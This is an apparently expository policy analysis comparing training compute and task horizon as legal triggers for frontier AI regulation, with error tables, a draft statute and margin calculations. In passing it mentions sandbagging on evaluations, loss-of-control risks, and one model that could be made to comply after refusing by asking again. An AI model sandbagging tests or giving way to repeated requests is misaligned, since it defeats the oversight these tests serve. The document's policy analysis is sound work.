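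A randomised trial compared novices who could use AI models from mid-2025 with novices who had only the internet. On its primary outcome, access to the models did not significantly raise the share who completed the laboratory work. With 153 participants, about 75 in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and its result does not cover the stronger models of 2026. It still shows that a model's high score on a knowledge test is weak evidence that a novice using it will succeed in the laboratory.

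The trial cannot show whether compute or horizon tracks dangerous capability better, because it was not designed to compare models that differed in either. To test this, researchers would have to give different models to several groups and see which groups' results improved. This would be expensive, and the models would be out of date by the time the results appeared.

Task horizon is probably of little use here. METR's tasks take place on a computer, and none involves handling cells or noticing that a culture has gone wrong. Task length is also a poor measure of expert knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models of early 2025 did almost as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) concludes that models' horizons on such a test cannot be measured robustly.

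Compute is more plausibly connected with knowledge, since a larger model trained on more text can retain more of it. The connection fails for specialised biological models. Heim and Koessler distinguish tools for a single biological task, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, from language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3. The single-task tools need so little compute that a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers.

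Task horizon would miss tools like AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. AlphaFold 2 cannot use a command line or work through a series of steps, so it would score close to zero on METR's task suite however useful it was to someone designing a protein. Legislators worried about such tools would need a separate trigger.

### AI research without supervision

Task horizon should work best for tracking the danger that AI models take over AI research and speed it up beyond human control, because METR's suite consists largely of software and machine-learning tasks. So far, the trend in task horizon has mainly predicted later task horizons. The growth rate METR measured during 2025 was consistent with the earlier trend, and models' task horizons then reached a full working day and more.

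It is less clear what those hours mean for research. METR reports that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of having a program check it. Much research is messy and needs this kind of human judgment. For example, a program can check whether a model has made some code faster, but a person has to judge whether the experiment was worth doing.

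The human times also overstate what a model could do for an experienced team. If contractors generally took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, as they did on repairs to METR's software, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time. The ratio comes from only a few repairs, but it helps explain how a model can have a horizon longer than a working day without replacing an employee.

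A single time horizon also averages over skills, whereas a research project needs all of them. METR expects the date at which AI research is automated to depend on progress in the last skills that models acquire. Suppose a model can complete two-day programming jobs but cannot tell a promising idea from a poor one. Its horizon may double twice more without correcting that weakness. A modest improvement in judgement could then correct it while barely changing the measured horizon.

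METR did not rely on a time horizon to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research, which reflects these limits. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 suggests that training compute tracks dangerous capability even less directly.

### Horizons outside software

A model has to carry out many steps in a row without help to attack a network, copy itself to other machines or run a research project. The case for task horizon is that it directly measures how long a task a model can complete this way. But a trigger meant to cover every kind of danger would need the measure to be valid for tasks outside software too.

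In July 2025, METR estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. On software, mathematics and science questions, the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. When the models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they grew at a similar rate. A model with a 100-minute horizon in software would have had a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes on these computer-use tasks.

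Inaccurate mouse clicks caused part of this gap. METR cites the developers of OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, who traced 75% of the failures they examined to such clicks. A better clicking tool might have lengthened the horizon a great deal without making the model more intelligent. This is a problem for a legal trigger because one awkward interface can hide most of what a model can do, and someone else may fix that interface.

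Self-driving improved much more slowly, with the horizon of Tesla's system doubling in about 20 months. In video understanding, video length hardly affected how often models answered questions correctly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% on videos under two minutes and 67% on those between half an hour and an hour. Extrapolating from those scores would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is not a useful measure of what the model can do.

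The horizon is therefore a sound measure only where longer tasks are reliably harder for models. METR found a strong relationship between task length and difficulty in programming contests. But in paid freelance programming, OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on expensive jobs than on cheap ones. This surprised the researchers because the work resembles other software tests. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* adds more broadly that horizons can differ by many orders of magnitude from task to task. When it was published, the best systems managed a little over 40% of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes, yet they could quickly find information in texts that would take a person days to read.

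METR's estimates are noisy, since many of the benchmarks had no human timings and some gave only an overall score. They are also from 2025, and models have probably improved since then in the fields that lagged. But a statute with a threshold of eight hours on software tasks would mainly address software and closely related dangers. It would cover other dangers only to the extent that the models posing them were also good at software.

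### Whether a filter has to track risk closely

The best-known objection to compute thresholds comes from the computer scientist Sara Hooker, whose *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) describes the relationship between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She notes that no legislature has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. If they cannot predict this, nobody can know whether a threshold is set at the right level.

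Much of her evidence consists of small models that outperform large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, for example, easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. The parameter method gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute. At the faster estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains, developers close that gap in well under a year. The example supports her claim that the relationship changes quickly, but it is weaker evidence that compute matters little at any given time.

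Hooker also considers a wider set of harms than most frontier AI laws cover. She points out that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more private information from their training data, and that both problems arise far below 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler agree that a compute threshold is the wrong tool for such harms. They would address copyright and privacy through requirements for all general-purpose models, and discrimination largely through rules on how organisations use AI.

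The two sides disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Heim and Koessler cite Hooker when they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Compute is linked to prediction error, prediction error to capability, and capability to risk. Each link is imperfect, so the overall correlation weakens at each step. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected the quantities, compute and risk would correlate at only 0.8³, or about 0.51. Measuring task horizon would skip the first two links, but general ability would still be an imperfect guide to a particular danger.

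They disagree with Hooker about the threshold's purpose, arguing that she overlooks its function as an initial filter. They compare it with the first step in the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of ecological risk, which checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. The agency studies the site thoroughly only if it does. Such a check can be crude as long as it misses few dangerous sites.

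Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the alternatives would hurt start-ups, because without a compute filter small companies would have to test models for dangerous capabilities they are very unlikely to have. The objection also applies to task horizon, because a developer has to pay for a test to learn its model's horizon.

If compute only has to act as a filter, it should be judged by how many dangerous models used too little of it to be caught. Events since 2024 have partly vindicated Hooker on this point. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results on short cyber tasks show that models can become much more capable while their counted compute stays level or falls. Heim and Koessler had expected that post-training would not let a model catch up with others pre-trained on orders of magnitude more compute, and that any weakening of the relationship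 between compute and capability would be gradual.

New dangers still seem to appear first in the models of the best-funded developers. Epoch AI lists ways in which compute has become a worse proxy, but still expects the most advanced capabilities to come from the developers that spend the most on it. In the AI Security Institute's tests, open models trailed the leading closed ones by six to ten months through most of 2025 and by four to seven months in 2026. A threshold close to the compute used to train the leading models would probably have caught the first models to reach each new level of cyber ability, but missed some of the cheaper models that reached it half a year later.

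Unlike a test, a compute threshold can also cover models whose dangers nobody foresaw. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using evaluations of dangerous capabilities only to calibrate the compute threshold, because they cannot reveal unforeseen failures. Task horizon is less prone to this problem, but it is still measured on a chosen set of tasks, which may miss a model's unfamiliar skills.

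Both measures track danger only indirectly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) ranks three kinds of capability indicator: compute is the coarsest and cheapest, ordinary benchmarks come next, and tests for specific dangers are the most accurate and most expensive. Task horizon belongs with the benchmarks in that ranking. Its advantage over compute is largest for dangers that require long work on a computer, and small or absent in biology.

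### Harm without a long task

Task horizon measures how long a model can work by itself, but some harm takes only a short exchange. A person with laboratory training who is stuck on one step of a dangerous procedure may need only one correct paragraph, and someone in a crisis may act on one bad reply.

Repeating a task many times does not make it a longer task either. METR explains that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work splits easily into independent pieces. Fraud often splits up the same way. If a skilled swindler needs ten minutes to write a convincing personal message, a model that writes a million of them has shown only a ten-minute horizon. The definition makes sense as a measure of difficulty, but it excludes harm from easy tasks done on an enormous scale.

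Compute is no better an indicator of such harm, since small models can write persuasive messages and a developer can cheaply fine-tune one on dangerous material. Models trained with a lot of compute or with a long task horizon are probably also better at giving expert advice, so either trigger will catch some of the models that matter here, but it will do so by tracking general ability, without any evidence about the harm itself. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, therefore proposes combining a capability trigger with separate safety benchmarks. The dangers it lists include harmful manipulation, for which task length is a poor guide.

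Neither training compute nor task horizon changes with the number of people who use a model. Yet a mediocre model with 200 million users can do more damage through a common fault than an excellent one used only within a single laboratory. Bommasani and colleagues name the number of users as a measure of downstream impact that a law can use alongside or instead of compute. The EU's Digital Services Act already places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

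Price and openness also affect reach, so two models with the same horizon can pose very different risks. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at the AI Security Institute's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the weaker model. An attacker with $85 could therefore make one attempt with Opus 4.6 or about 70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anybody can also download DeepSeek-V4-Pro and run it without the developer seeing how they use it. When it refused a task, the AI Security Institute could usually get it to comply by asking again.

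Neither training compute nor task horizon measures what users intend, or what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe. The capability could still be dangerous, since attackers may need time to learn how to use it, and defenders had the same tools. A regulator therefore cannot confirm a threshold merely by waiting to see whether models above it cause disasters.

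## How to write a rule that uses both measures

A legislature can combine training compute and task horizon in three ways. It can regulate models that cross either threshold, regulate only models that cross both, or use compute to decide which models must take a horizon test. The choice affects how many risky models the law misses, how many harmless ones it catches, and how many expensive tests it requires.

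### Either, both, or one after the other

Suppose each measure alone misses 20% of risky models and wrongly catches 10% of harmless ones, and the errors are independent. If crossing either threshold is enough, the rule misses only the risky models that both measures miss, or 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them, but it wrongly catches 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of harmless models. If a model must cross both thresholds, the rule misses 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of risky models and wrongly catches 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmless ones.

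The number of tests also matters. The table assumes 200 models, of which 20 are risky, and a regulator that knows every model's compute. The looser compute threshold and the lower horizon trigger each miss 5% of risky models and catch 30% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Risky models missed | Harmless models caught | Horizon tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| Either threshold is enough | 4% | 19% | 166 |
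| Both thresholds required | 36% | 1% | 34 |
| Looser compute threshold, then horizon | 24% | 3% | 73 |
| Looser compute threshold, then lower horizon trigger | 10% | 9% | 73 |

The "either" rule misses the fewest risky models, but the regulator has to test all 166 models below the compute threshold, only 4 of which are risky. The regulator can avoid this by testing horizon only for models above the compute threshold. With unchanged thresholds, however, this two-step rule puts the same models under the stricter duties as a rule that requires a model to exceed both. It misses fewer risky models only if the legislature lowers the thresholds. With both lowered, it misses half as many risky models as compute alone and catches slightly fewer harmless ones.

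### Why the errors probably coincide

Independence means that a risky model below the compute threshold is no more likely than any other risky model to have a short horizon. This is doubtful, because both measures track general ability. A specialised biological tool can be dangerous with little training compute and almost no task horizon, so it falls below both thresholds. A developer that under-reports compute may also try to lower its model's score on the horizon test.

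The choice of rule matters less when the two tests make more of their errors on the same models. If the horizon test misses half of the risky models that the compute test misses, instead of a fifth, the "either" rule misses 10% of risky models instead of 4%. If the horizon test catches half of the harmless models that the compute test wrongly catches, the "either" rule wrongly catches 15% of harmless models instead of 19%. Requiring both thresholds would miss 30% of risky models and wrongly catch 5% of harmless ones.

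Distillation and reasoning training can give some models a long horizon with little counted compute. The horizon test is most useful for these models because a compute threshold misses them. Nobody can yet estimate the overall effect of combining the two measures, because no published study has compared them on the same set of dangerous models.

These gaps are a reason to allow more than two criteria. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a law should not use training compute alone, and that compute probably works best as an easily applied first filter. They want legislators to choose criteria that fit the law's purpose, so a law against misuse would use tests of the relevant skills, and a law about large-scale disruption would use measures of a model's impact. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest one threshold for general ability and others for specific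 dangers, each sufficient by itself. A specialised biological model could then come under the law without crossing the compute or task-horizon threshold.

### A two-stage draft

The following draft uses compute for early notice and task horizon for fuller testing. Its numbers are examples.

1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of cumulative compute shall notify the regulator before training begins and explain its estimate.
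2. Before the developer releases the model or puts it to wide use inside the company, an independent tester whom the regulator appoints shall measure its 50% horizon on the official task suite.
3. If the upper end of the 95% confidence interval reaches 14 hours, the developer shall allow fuller testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and shall wait for the results before release.
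4. The tester shall measure the horizon again before each major upgrade, and every six months while the model remains in use.
5. The regulator may exempt a model that scores clearly below a reference model with a short horizon on a set of inexpensive benchmarks.
6. The regulator may order a test of a model below the compute threshold if its benchmark results, or its distillation from a stronger model, suggest a long horizon.
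7. The regulator may add separate triggers for dangers that task horizon does not capture, and may replace either measure after public consultation.

The compute threshold is half the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because good-faith estimates of the same training run can differ by about a factor of two. It also covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pre-training compute is just below the EU's threshold. Notification takes little work, so the legislature can accept covering more models unnecessarily than it could if the rule required an audit.

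*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting teacher models used for distillation. It also argues that leaving out repeated calculations and discarded branches of training would let developers exclude much of their work from the total. Counting all of this would close the distillation gap in the first clause, but the total would then measure the effort behind a model more than the compute that shaped its parameters.

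The second clause covers internal use because a company can run a capable model for months without selling it. The regulator appoints the tester so that the developer cannot choose a lenient one or weaken the elicitation. The protections against sandbagging discussed earlier would also apply to the test.

The draft still has to define a major upgrade. Measuring added compute is not enough, because a little reasoning training can greatly improve a model. The definition could include any new reinforcement learning run, any new scaffold in the developer's product, and any large increase in the inference budget. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. They also suggest automated checks on models in commercial use, so that regulators don't have to rely on developers to report every change. These checks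 could detect that a model had changed, but not whether its task horizon had grown.

### How to set the margin

A trigger should be lower than the level that worries the legislature, because capability can grow between tests. If H is the horizon of concern, m the number of months between tests and d the doubling time in months, the trigger is:

trigger = H / 2^(m/d)

Suppose the level of concern is 40 hours, about a working week, and testers measure the horizon every six months. If horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 between tests, so the trigger should be about 14 hours. In January 2026, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, they grow about 4.1-fold in six months, and the trigger falls to about 10 hours.

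| Doubling time | Test every 3 months | Test every 6 months | Test every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 30 hours | 22 hours | 12 hours |
| 4 months | 24 hours | 14 hours | 5 hours |
| 89 days | 20 hours | 10 hours | 2.3 hours |

The 40-hour level is an example, and no study shows that serious danger begins there. According to press reports on METR's newer tests, the latest models can already finish some tasks of about this length. A legislature would have to choose its own level, preferably based on tests of dangerous capabilities, and repeat the calculation.

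The doubling times describe successive leading models, and a single model probably improves more slowly after release. If better post-training and scaffolds doubled a model's horizon in a year, a trigger of about 28 hours would be low enough. The shorter doubling time is still the safer assumption, because an upgrade can include much of what the developer has learned from its next model. The interval should also include the time needed to test and respond. If this takes a month, the interval grows from six months to seven, and the trigger for a four-month doubling time falls from 14 to 12 hours.

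None of this allows for measurement error. A model with an estimated horizon of 13 hours would fall below a 14-hour trigger. But if the interval around that estimate has the same proportions as Claude Mythos Preview's, it runs from about 7 to 45 hours, so the model's true horizon might already be past 40 hours.

Using the upper end of the interval, as the draft does, protects against this. The drawback is that a model with such an interval would face fuller testing once its estimate reached about 4 hours. If the lower end had to reach 14 hours instead, the estimate would need to be about 26 hours, which would remove much of the margin.

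The interval also makes the choice between a 10-hour and a 14-hour threshold matter, because Claude Opus 4.5's interval ends at 12.2 hours. The draft would exempt it from fuller testing with the 14-hour threshold but not with the 10-hour one. A regulator could narrow the interval by paying for more long tasks, which would spare some harmless models the fuller testing.

### A composite benchmark score

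Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a cheaper measure of general ability. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming problems). After putting the scores on a common scale, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that best separates the models. The sum accounted for 69% of the variation:

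score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Each benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1. The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses. Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrated this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gives a threshold of 0.99. By July 2025 they already considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic choice.

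This score classifies some models differently from compute. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, scores 0.52 and falls below the GPT-4o threshold. DeepSeek-V3 scores 1.83 and is above the threshold, although its pre-training took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3.

The ranking is fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one benchmark, about 96% of model pairs kept their order. But DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66, lower than a small Llama 2 model, because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this error and present the table as a proof of concept. In a legal test, the same error would have exempted one of the stronger models in the sample.

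The composite score also needs regular maintenance. Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the benchmarks, thresholds and instructions every six months, and retire a benchmark when the three best models come within one percentage point of its ceiling. They would raise the threshold as the most advanced models improve, which suits the AI Act because its definition is relative to those models, but doesn't suit a law that targets a fixed level of danger.

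As a guide, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark too demanding if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. A full horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. But the four benchmarks in the worked example consist of short problems, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can sustain a long attack. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend adding software and machine-learning tasks that models carry out with tools, but only in the last step, because these cost the most. The composite score is therefore better suited to the exemption in the draft's fifth clause than to replacing the horizon test.

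Joaquin Vanschoren, one of Hobbhahn's co-authors, describes a similar order of testing in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. All general-purpose models would first go through a cheap screen for general ability and for warning signs of manipulation or loss of control. Models above the threshold, and any model meant for a high-risk use such as medical diagnosis, would then be tested for specific dangers. The paper lists METR's time horizon among the early measures of loss-of-control risk.

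### Revenue, spending and users

Revenue and spending are easy to find in a company's accounts. Existing US laws use revenue to reserve their strictest duties for large developers. Regulating developers instead of models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, suits duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting models from theft or supervising internal use. But company size is a poor predictor of which models are dangerous.

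A developer's spending is a better indication of what it is building than its revenue. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a training-cost threshold of $100 million. But two developers can pay very different amounts for the same chips, and Bommasani and colleagues consider monetary cost harder to compare across developers than compute. A threshold based on total AI research spending would be harder to avoid by redesigning one training run and would include experiments and post-training, but it would not show which of the company's models needs testing.

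Neither compute nor task horizon measures how many people use a model. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. They are mainly concerned with bias, because a slight political slant that has little effect in one conversation may shift public opinion across millions. They expect such harm to be less severe than the worst misuse of a very capable model, but think it is almost certainly happening already.

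Under the proposal, companies offering a model would report its number of users every month. A company that accesses the model through an API may count as one user while serving two million people through its own app, so it would have to report too. The duty to report would depend on the number of users rather than company size, because a small company can serve many people. Surveys would not work well, since people often don't know which version of a model they are using.

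A model's reach is known only after release, so it cannot trigger a test before release. Wide reach also calls for different duties, such as checking the model for bias. A legislature that cares about both kinds of harm should set a separate threshold and separate duties for reach.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) suggests measuring another quantity, agency, which is how firmly a model holds preferences, how much it works without oversight and how persistently it pursues a goal. The paper argues that task-length tests mix agency with ability. It proposes estimating agency from the model's internal activity, but this method still needs validation, so it is too early to use it as a legal trigger.

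### A definition that an agency maintains

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a capability-based definition with the private sector and update it regularly. The agency would still need something to measure, so this is mainly a way to choose the test and keep it current, rather than an alternative to task horizon. An agency can replace an outdated task suite in weeks, while a legislature may need a year.

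US law limits how much Congress can leave for an agency to decide. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points to the end of *Chevron* deference, which means courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and to the rise of the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. A statute should therefore name the risks, list the permitted measures and expressly allow the agency to change the thresholds. The EU's delegated acts already work roughly this way.

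An agency with too much discretion can also leave developers unsure what will trigger regulation. The advocacy group ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If so, developers face the restrictions of a trigger without being able to plan for them. Publishing the threshold and scoring method while keeping the test tasks private would avoid most of this problem.

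### Cost, legal certainty and small developers

Applying both measures takes more work than applying one. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Testing each of them twice a year for two weeks would take one team 308 weeks, so it would require about six teams working all year. The draft's lower compute threshold would add more models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI.

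The draft therefore needs the exemption for clearly weaker models. Many of the 77 are old or far behind the leaders, and a few days of benchmarks would be enough to exempt them. The regulator should be able to overrule a suspiciously low score. Even with the exemption, a government that cannot pay for several testing teams should start with notification and test only the strongest models.

Companies can also object that they will not know before training whether fuller testing applies. The draft cannot remove this uncertainty, but it can limit the consequences. A developer above the compute threshold knows it will face a horizon test and can allow time for it. The law could fix the task suite and scoring method for each model on the day of notification and apply later versions only from the next scheduled test. If a correction then lowers the measured horizon below the trigger, the extra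 duties should end.

Compute thresholds originally protected small developers almost automatically. CSET notes that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, more than most small companies can afford. The draft's threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is easier to reach. At 40% utilisation, it takes about 3.5 million hours on H100 chips, or roughly $7 million if a chip is assumed to rent for $2 an hour. A company that can afford this can also write a notification, but Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups might abandon a product if they could not manage even a basic audit.

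It would be better to exempt small companies from paying for the test than from the test itself, which would leave out efficient developers whose models may be as dangerous as those of larger rivals. Brundage and colleagues mention a levy on the industry and a fund run by the regulator as possible ways to pay auditors, though they do not recommend a particular approach. Either would also remove testers' incentive to please the companies that pay them. The levy could rise with revenue, which is a reasonable measure of what a developer can afford, though a poor guide to how dangerous its models are.
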